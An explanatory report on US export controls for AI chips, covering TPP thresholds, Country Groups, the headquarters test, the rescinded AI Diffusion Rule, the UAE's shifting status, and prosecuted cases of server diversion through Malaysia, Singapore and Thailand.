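# Diversion risk in AI chip export controls and the case of the United Arab Emirates

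## What the controls cover and how AI chips reach their buyers

An AI chip is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Many other countries can buy them with fewer conditions, so a company in a third country can lawfully buy chips and then ship them to China, or keep them and rent their computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. There is a continuing dispute in American export policy over how far Washington can prevent this and how much doing so would harm trade with the countries in between. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has been central to that dispute. The United States began requiring a license for chip shipments there in 2023, then gave the country favored status in July 2026. Four months later it placed new license requirements on Malaysia, Singapore,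 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sold there would be shipped onward.

### Why the United States restricts the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American controls on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It issued its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and they took effect in stages that month. At first, the new license requirement applied only to China.

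According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and to improve the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also accused the Chinese government of using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens without regard for human rights. It cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. That policy makes it harder for sellers to judge how their chips will be used, because a civilian buyer's name on an order is weak evidence of civilian use.

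A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put more emphasis on AI models in justifying the controls. It argued that models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted them to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it most of its powers and in which Congress linked national security to American leadership in science and technology.

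*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, argues that leadership in AI depends partly on the amount of computing power a country has, because more of it lets the country train bigger models, run more copies of them and support more AI companies. The institute projected that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. Unrestricted sales of one older Nvidia chip, the H200, would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because nobody knew how much China would buy or how well developers would exploit the special features of the newest chips.

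The enforcement needed depends on whether the aim is to prevent military use or to preserve the overall lead. Even a small leak could matter a good deal if it supplies a single weapons laboratory. The overall lead depends on China's total stock of computing power, so there a leak matters in proportion to its size, and a few hundred diverted chips are close to irrelevant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review nearly all applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January 2026 for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United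 States. The change applies only to exports directly from the United States, so sending an H200 to China from a third country is still subject to the presumption of denial.

### Which chips count

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They include the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of product a code. In October 2022 BIS added 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. The second code matters because AI chips are mostly shipped inside servers, commonly four or eight to a machine. BIS later marked the entries for other products that can contain such chips, so that a server stays under the chip controls even if a feature such as encryption puts it under another code. All of these products are usually called "advanced computing items". Since November 2026, following an executive order on terminology, BIS has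 written "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where its earlier rules had "AI".

What brings a chip under 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP). The formula, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is the step D = A × B + C, which neural networks repeat in enormous numbers. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts that step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is generally just the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. Chips work faster on shorter numbers,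 at some cost in accuracy, and the formula evens this out: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, makes a good worked example, with one trap. Manufacturers like to advertise speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, whereas TPP uses the speed without it. For the SXM version of the chip, the University of Tübingen lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits, both with sparsity. According to a footnote in the H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the speeds without sparsity are half as high. So:

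- at 8 bits, 3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832
- at 16 bits, 1,979 ÷ 2 × 16 = 15,832

(If the two had differed, the higher would have counted.) The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800.

Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph of the entry. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also covered if its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters, reaches 5.92. Without a density test, a designer could stay below 4,800 by splitting one large chip into several small ones for the customer to wire together. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which is correct only for the 1,600 threshold.

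A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker data-center chips. Neither paragraph covers chips for other markets, such as gaming, if their TPP is below 4,800. Graphics processors (GPUs), tensor processors and custom-built accelerators all count if they meet the numerical thresholds.

### Country Groups

Whether a controlled chip needs a license depends largely on its destination. The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, and one country can belong to several. Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, D:4 those of missile concern, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. For export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026); the rules name Macau separately. Group A:5 lists favored partners, and A:6 ranks a step below it. Since 2023, BIS has used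 these groups to extend the chip controls well beyond China.

### Why US law follows the chip

American export law covers more than goods leaving American ports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that fixes their scope, has separate definitions for three kinds of movement:

- An *export* is a shipment out of the United States.
- A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
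- An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all need a license. For example, a data center company in a third country might lawfully buy a server with eight H100s and later sell it to a local dealer, which is an in-country transfer. If the dealer then ships the server to a firm in Shenzhen, that is a reexport to a D:5 country, and the dealer needs a BIS license even though neither party is American and the server may never have been in the United States.

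The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the item rather than the seller, and they cover all US-origin goods wherever they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) tells foreign companies that an item stays under the EAR however many times it changes hands.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so they are not obviously of US origin. BIS addresses this with "foreign direct product" rules, which can bring a foreign-made item under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The October 2022 rule created one such provision for advanced computing.

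The seller of a product covered by the EAR has to work out whether the sale needs a license, which depends on the product's code, the country of final destination, who will use the product, and for what. An H100 that needs no license for one country may need one for its neighbor, and a buyer on a US blacklist can trigger a license requirement in a country where the sale would otherwise need none.

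### From Nvidia to the data center

On paper, the law continues to apply to a chip after it is sold, but the companies that sell it give up control of it fairly early. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the trade works. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from companies that build the chips into complete servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others buy through distributors. Only a few distributors are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms all over the world, and the resellers supply the data centers.

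At its longest, the chain runs from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and finally a data center. Nvidia can know a good deal about a data center that buys from it directly. When it sells to an intermediary, what it learns about later buyers depends on what others choose to tell it. Resellers are the weakest point in the chain because there are so many of them and they may sell to other resellers.

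Legal responsibility also weakens at about the same point. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. The term covers more than admitted knowledge. If a transaction shows warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, the exporter must inquire and may not protect itself by avoiding information. The foreign reseller is liable too. BIS can impose civil penalties on it, and the Justice Department can seek an indictment and extradition. But investigators generally need a foreign government's cooperation to trace a server through a foreign company's records.

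The US government's records have a similar limit. Before an export, the seller or its freight agent files the shipment's details electronically, and BIS can read the filing. Added up over time, these filings show what left the United States and for whom, but not what is in a particular building today. A server shipped directly from a factory in Asia to a buyer in a third country produces no such filing, because it never passes through the United States.

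### Diversion, transit hubs and remote access

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its authorization does not cover. Smuggling H100s from Southeast Asia into China is a clear example. A chip can also be diverted without crossing a border, if its licensed owner transfers it to an unauthorized company in the same country.

A transit hub, such as Singapore or the UAE, is a country through which much trade passes on its way elsewhere. Onward shipments are hard to monitor there even if the government is honest, because thousands of crates arrive and leave again every day, and one more crate of servers attracts no notice. Legally, an export that passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final destination. Someone who wants to get around the rules therefore has to make the hub look like the final destination, with a local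 buyer and a plausible local use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now applies the idea of diversion risk to whole countries. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justified the new license requirements of November 2026 by describing the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Such a requirement lets officials examine the buyer before the sale, but it does not show them where the chip is a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls on chips assume somebody can check on users after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide the means to do either.

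Physical diversion is different from remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without possessing them. A Chinese company that rents time on H100s in a Malaysian data center gets much of the benefit of owning them, but the chips stay with their lawful buyer, and an inspector who counted the servers would find none missing. Until November 2026, the chip controls dealt mainly with who received the hardware. Since then, a data center can also need a license to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

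## How license rules reach third countries

Most American goods can go to most countries without a license. AI chips are an exception. BIS can require a license based on where a chip is going, where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, how the chip was made, whether the buyer is on a blacklist, or what the seller knows. A sale in a third country that falls outside one of these requirements can still come under another. BIS has made most of its rule changes since 2022 to catch sales that fell outside all of them.

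### Licenses by destination

The least targeted control is a license requirement that applies to a whole country. If a product falls under the chip controls and its final destination is a listed country, the seller has to apply to BIS for a license before shipping it. The application identifies the product, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. Officials can approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

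At first the list consisted of China and Macau. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded it to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, effective November 17. BIS said it added the countries because chips sold to them might be diverted to China or Macau.

BIS used the three groups as a substitute for a list of diversion risks, which did not exist. It had drawn up the groups for other purposes, and they were a poor measure of the risk of chip smuggling. The UAE needed a license for chips from November 2023 because it was in D:4, the missile group, but a country's record on missile technology is a weak indicator of how easily servers can be diverted through its ports. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil were in none of the three groups, so chips could go there without a license.

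As written, the license requirement was mild for a country like the UAE. BIS reviewed applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau under a presumption of approval. This became a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

Sellers could export some products without applying for a license, under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It covered the weaker data-center chips of paragraph 3A090.b and powerful chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers, such as the strongest gaming cards. Sellers could send these to D:1 and D:4 countries without notifying BIS, provided the buyer was not military. Before sending them to China, sellers had to notify BIS and wait for a 25-day review to end.

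A destination license works only if sellers state the destination truthfully. A smuggler who writes "Kuala Lumpur" on the papers for a server meant for Shenzhen has broken the law, but if Malaysia is not on the list of countries that require a license, no official sees a license application. The requirement also gives smugglers a reason to move their business from listed countries to unlisted ones. This is a reason to list more countries, although doing so means paperwork and delay for more honest buyers.

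### Where the buyer's parent company is

A license requirement based only on destination doesn't cover a Chinese company that buys chips through a subsidiary in an unlisted country. The October 2023 rule therefore added a headquarters test. A seller needs a license to ship chips even to an unlisted country if it knows they are going to a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so placing holding companies in between does not avoid the requirement.

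The test applies even in the closest American allies. A seller can ship H100s to a Japanese company in Tokyo without a license, but needs one to ship them to a Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary there. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to prevent Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their AI models on them.

The test is easy to apply to a well-known Chinese company but much harder to apply to an obscure one, and headquarters are only a rough guide to who controls a company or uses its chips. A company that Chinese founders run from Singapore, under a Singaporean parent, does not count as Chinese under the test. Until November 2026, the test also did not prevent sales to a Malaysian-owned data center that rented all its chips to a Chinese customer. A front company with a nominal local owner also escapes the test as long as nobody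 investigates who is behind it.

### Chips made outside the United States

The destination license and the headquarters test apply only to chips that are subject to the EAR. Whether a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan is subject to the EAR usually depends on the foreign direct product rule, which has its own geographical limits.

In October 2022 the advanced computing provision covered chips going to China or Macau. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The extended provision also covered chips going anywhere if a company from Macau or a D:5 country took part in the deal as purchaser, intermediary, final recipient or end user.

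This left a gap. A server that a Taiwanese company built and sold directly to a Malaysian firm could fall outside the provision until someone tried to send it on to China, though it might still come under the EAR for another reason, such as its American components. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the provision worldwide. BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026 while formally rescinding most of the rest of the rule. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, calls keeping it a major development. Without the worldwide reach, a license requirement for Malaysia might have covered servers shipped from California and missed identical ones shipped from Taiwan.

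Foreign manufacturers also need a way to recognize a controlled chip from a customer's design. In 2023 BIS told chip factories to treat as suspicious any order from a listed country or a Chinese-owned company for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses such memory. Companies can also pass a written certificate up or down the supply chain to warn each other that an item is covered.

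A Chinese chip designer could still place its order through a company in a third country. To counter that, the Bureau of Industry and Security added due diligence rules for factories and chip packagers in January 2025. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip under 3A090.a unless the designer is approved or authorized, or the factory can overcome the presumption in another way. The November 2026 rule removed some of those other ways for designers in countries where AI chips need a license.

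Even so, a dealer in Asia with no business in the United States may never have heard of the foreign direct product rule, or may have decided that the risk of punishment is small.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is a BIS blacklist of foreign companies, research institutes and individuals that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a license, often everything under the EAR, including goods that other buyers can get without one. BIS usually refuses the applications. The requirement applies to the listed party wherever it does business, so BIS can cut off one Malaysian reseller without affecting other buyers in Malaysia.

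BIS can also list many companies at once. It announced 140 additions in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), a summary of that month's changes.

BIS can list a company only after learning what it is doing, and by then some of the chips have usually gone. The people behind the company can register another one under a new name in a few days. Listing therefore does more damage to a large business with a reputation, factories and long-standing suppliers than to a reseller with few assets.

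### What the seller has to know

The headquarters test, as BIS wrote it in 2023, applies only if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a Chinese-owned company. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The mere possibility that a server could end up in China, which exists for nearly any server, is not enough.

Suppose a distributor receives an order for 50 AI servers from a Malaysian company that is three months old. The company has no track record in computing, offers to pay cash and wants delivery to a freight forwarder. Each of these facts is a recognized red flag, though none proves diversion, and together they oblige the distributor to ask questions. If the customer produces a data center lease, a power contract and a credible list of users, the sale can go ahead. If the customer produces nothing, the distributor should either drop the sale or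 apply for a license and let BIS decide, because a distributor that ships anyway will have trouble claiming ignorance later.

BIS added five red flags for advanced computing in October 2023, but they mostly concern chip manufacturing and supercomputers. One is that the customer is known to make products for companies in D:5 countries that are involved with supercomputers. The flags were of little use to a distributor selling finished servers.

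On May 13, 2025, BIS published guidance specifically on the diversion of AI chips. Its warning signs included customers that had bought no such hardware before October 2022 and data centers that could not show they had the power, cooling and space to run it. BIS also advised sellers to check when a customer was founded and who owned it.

The reasoning behind both warning signs is sound. China lost legal access to the best chips in October 2022, so a buyer that appeared afterwards may be serving Chinese demand, and a building without enough power cannot be where the servers will run. But the date is a weak signal by itself, and much easier to explain innocently than an inadequate power supply, because many honest companies entered AI computing in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, less than two months after the first controls.

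Invoices can help show that companies further down the supply chain knew they were handling controlled goods. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters to put the control code for AI chips and servers on the commercial invoice, so that the foreign recipient knows what it has bought. A dealer in Singapore with such an invoice on file cannot easily claim that it thought the servers were uncontrolled.

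The main limit of the knowledge standard is that a seller's liability depends on what it could have known at the time. A distributor that asks the right questions and receives convincing lies has probably complied with the law, even if the chips end up in China. Sellers also have little incentive to ask hard questions, because they lose money when the answers reveal a problem.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

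After the 2023 rule, sellers could still ship AI chips to most of the world without a destination license. On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license for AI chips worldwide, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different countries.

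Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could have bought chips with few restrictions outside the arms-embargoed countries. For China and the rest of D:5, refusal would have remained the norm. Most other countries fell in between, including the UAE and the five that BIS singled out in November 2026. Each of them would have had a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. With the H100's TPP of 15,832, that comes to

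790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer each year, fell under a separate exception and did not count toward the cap. Large data center companies could also apply for a trusted status, called "validated end user", if they met security and reporting conditions. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a universal version, which let them build in most countries but limited how much of their computing power they could place abroad. Companies from countries in between, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, could get a national version, which covered one country at a time and had its own, higher cap.

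Unlike the other tools, a cap limits the damage even if detection fails completely, because chips that never reach a country cannot be diverted from it. But it treats a well-run data center and a smuggler's warehouse alike, which is why the rule also needed the trusted status.

The new obligations were due to begin on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that the outlines of the replacement were not yet fully settled. The rule's text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months.

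### A year of doubt over Chinese subsidiaries

Crowell & Moring, another American law firm, explains how leaving the AI Diffusion Rule on the books but unenforced made the status of the 2023 headquarters test unclear. The test was originally a separate provision in part 744 of the EAR, which deals with end users and end uses. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to part 742 and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS said that it would not enforce the new requirements, it did not spell out whether the older test still applied, so an exporter could reasonably wonder whether it still needed a license to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

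BIS answered on May 31, 2026, with guidance confirming that the headquarters test still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS explained that the non-enforcement policy covered only sales involving no company from Macau or a D:5 country.

Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* described this as a move to close a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier. Some officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

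The officials have a good legal case. The requirement never left the EAR, and an agency does not normally repeal an existing rule by announcing that it will not enforce a new one. But sellers rely on what an agency says it will enforce, and BIS took more than a year to clear up a doubt that one sentence could have prevented. An exporter prosecuted for a sale during that time could cite BIS's announcement in its defense.

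If the headquarters test applied throughout, every unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary during that year was a violation, and Crowell & Moring advises companies to consider reporting such sales voluntarily. In the guidance, however, BIS told genuine data center operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using or servicing the chips they had, which in effect let chips already at Chinese subsidiaries stay there. The assurance mattered because the EAR separately forbid people to use or service an item they know was exported illegally.

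It is unclear how many did. One anonymous chip industry source told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. This single estimate has no published method, so it is at best a hint that the number was not trivial.

### The five-country license of November 2026

An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, and restored the earlier requirement for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the headquarters test as part of existing law, which should settle whether the test still applies.

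The rule then added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS drew up this list specifically because of diversion, unlike the D groups. The rule's background section calls the risk in these countries "unacceptable", a stricter standard than the summary's "higher-than-normal", since a risk can be above average and still tolerable. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, regardless of their Country Group, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

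The requirement covers reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports, which may be its most useful feature for enforcement. Before November 2026, a Malaysian dealer could generally sell a server to another Malaysian firm without a license, and BIS had a case only if it could connect the sale to China or to another forbidden buyer or use. Now the unlicensed local sale is itself a violation. Investigators can intervene at the first step of a smuggling route without reconstructing the whole route, although they still need somebody in Malaysia to show them the records.

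Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same servers. Morrison Foerster explains that the exemption depends on the final recipient or end user, and that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file reports. The exemption probably exists because BIS can punish an American parent directly. It relies on American companies to keep control of their hardware and know their customers.

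BIS also threatened the governments themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider a range of consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for AI chips
- a lower standing in the US export control system
- Entity List entries and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

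The penalties on companies were already familiar. Import restrictions would be a bigger step because they would affect a country's own sales to the United States, most of which have nothing to do with AI chips. The threat could give a government a reason to police its resellers even if the chips do no harm at home. The rule's summary does not specify how much evasion a government can fail to stop before it counts as tolerating it, which gives the United States wide discretion over which countries to penalize.

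The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that this one was directed and "written by" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027, and its details may change.

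The UAE is not one of the five countries, and the rule's summary mentions no change in how it is treated. Restrictions on the UAE had eased in July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5 and allowed approved recipients there to buy AI chips without a license. These recipients include the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 and American companies operating in the country, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

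Emirati buyers received different treatment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that BIS promised to "favorably review" license applications involving the state-backed investment firm MGX, so such sales still needed a license in July. The 2023 system that BIS has now restored excluded countries in A:5. If that exclusion applies to the UAE without further conditions, sales to a buyer like MGX may no longer need a destination license. The threat to lower a country's standing, the headquarters test, and the new controls on data centers with Chinese customers all apply to the UAE as they do to other countries.

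### One server and three buyers

The table shows the effect of these changes by listing whether the published rules required a license to sell a single server containing eight H100s to each of three buyers: a Malaysian-owned firm in Malaysia, an Emirati-owned firm in the UAE, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. None of the buyers is on the Entity List, and the seller knows who owns them.

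| Period | Malaysian firm | Emirati firm | Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No | No | No |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | No | Yes, with a presumption of approval | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it from May 2025 | Not for one server; yes for large orders | Not for one server; yes for large orders | Yes |
| May 2025 to November 2026, as BIS enforced the rules | No | Yes until July 2026; then no for approved recipients | Yes, though sellers had reason to doubt it until May 31, 2026 |
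| Since November 19, 2026 | Yes | No for approved recipients | Yes |

In the first year, a Chinese company could legally buy the server through a foreign subsidiary, as long as the server stayed outside China. The headquarters test has blocked such purchases since November 2023, apart from a period of confusion in 2025 and 2026.

In late 2023, the Emirati firm needed a license because of a list about missiles, and the Malaysian firm did not need one. Three years later, the Malaysian firm needs a license on the stated ground of diversion, while an approved Emirati firm is exempt. The Malaysian firm would be exempt if its ultimate parent were American.

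The answers for the Chinese subsidiary depend on the seller knowing who owns it. If a local nominee holds the shares and the seller has no reason to suspect anything, the subsidiary looks like the Malaysian firm in the first column. Until November 2026, such a subsidiary could have bought the server without the seller applying to BIS. Now the seller has to apply, which gives officials a chance to find the Chinese owner before the server ships.

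## How chips have been diverted through third countries

In most documented cases, a company outside China ordered AI servers, named itself or another local firm as the end user, and then sent the servers on to China. The details come mainly from American indictments, whose allegations prosecutors have yet to prove. Police and customs officers in Singapore and Malaysia have published less. Researchers have added findings from trade data and Chinese procurement records.

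The headline figures in these cases are easy to misread because they can be the value of everything an intermediary bought, of only the part that prosecutors say reached China, or of orders that the seller never filled.

### Orders placed through an intermediary

The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing one of its co-founders, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of conspiring to send servers to China without licenses. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes the alleged route. The two Super Micro insiders directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the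 United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

False records described Company-1 as the end user, and when inspectors came, the conspirators showed them dummy servers. On this account, Super Micro's own compliance staff were among those deceived.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2026) gives that figure as the value of the chips the men conspired to smuggle, but prosecutors give a figure for China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the total, went there. They evidently believe the true amount is higher, because they also write of "massive quantities" reaching China over the whole scheme.

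Those few weeks came just before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's new obligations were due to begin. The timing may reflect a rush to ship before the deadline, although the prosecutors do not offer that explanation. If exports to Company-1's country needed no destination license at the time, as with Malaysia or Singapore, only Super Micro had to believe the false papers.

According to Fortune, the servers contained Nvidia's H200 and newer B200 chips. Each defendant faces three conspiracy counts, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself. In a statement quoted by CFO Dive, the company said the alleged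 conduct contravened its policies and compliance controls.

A similar plan failed without inside help. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with trying to buy servers from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Gerut, citing court records, reports that one of the three ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with chips that needed a license for China. The group presented phony buyers in Thailand as the end users, but a company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The group's later attempt to order another 500 servers also failed.

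The $170 million is the price of an order for servers that were never delivered. The case is fairly good evidence that a seller's checks can stop outsiders. Those checks are much weaker when the people giving false answers include one of the seller's board members, as prosecutors say happened at Super Micro.

### Freight through Malaysia and Singapore

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server dealer near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled to China at more than $300 million. Because that figure covers servers allegedly smuggled to China, it is more comparable to the $510 million in the Super Micro case than to the $2.5 billion.

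Prosecutors allege that Earthmade bought GPU servers in 2023 and 2024 and routed them through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permissible end users and destinations (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hardware included H100s, A100s from the previous generation, and powerful gaming cards.

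Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally earn money by moving other people's goods, so payments on that scale suggest that someone else was the real customer. The owner faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

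An earlier case also involved Singapore and Malaysia. In August 2025, according to Rajaraman and colleagues, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in the two countries. The alleged shipments began in October 2022, the month of the first controls, and continued until July 2025.

A front company can also be American. In November 2025 federal authorities arrested four men over chips that traveled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors say the group used a fake real estate company in Tampa, Florida, as its front. A sale to such a company would have looked domestic to a supplier, and domestic sales need no export license.

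Gerut reports that, according to prosecutors, 400 A100s went to China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two more attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. The case is much smaller than Super Micro's, but prosecutors distinguish the chips that arrived from those that did not.

Guilty pleas are much rarer than charges. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

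### The fraud case in Singapore

Singapore has prosecuted similar conduct as fraud under its own laws. The key question in such a case is whether the buyer lied to the supplier, so a court can convict without deciding where the servers ended up.

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 after an anonymous tip. By July 2026 the charges covered four people and four companies, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). Three of the companies belong to the Aperia Group, and the fourth is Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025, three Aperia executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. In November 2023, the man who controlled Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro that his firm would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

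Preliminary investigations indicated that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The authorities thought the servers most likely contained items under American export controls. Police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

In mid-November 2026, Singapore charged a fifth person in the case, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), police say the two companies obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces 41 charges, one for each transaction, for allegedly consenting, as a key officer of both companies, to their money laundering (CNA, *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*,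 2026). The reasoning appears to be that if Aperia got the servers by deceiving its suppliers, a company that bought them with reason to suspect this was handling the proceeds of a crime.

Some reporting on the 917 servers goes beyond the evidence. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls them smuggled, while the article says more cautiously that they "may contain" Nvidia chips. The money laundering charges concern how Superphi and NJ Global Financial acquired the servers, and in their account of the wider case, police trace the goods only as far as Malaysia. China may well have been the destination, but the police would need more evidence to establish that.

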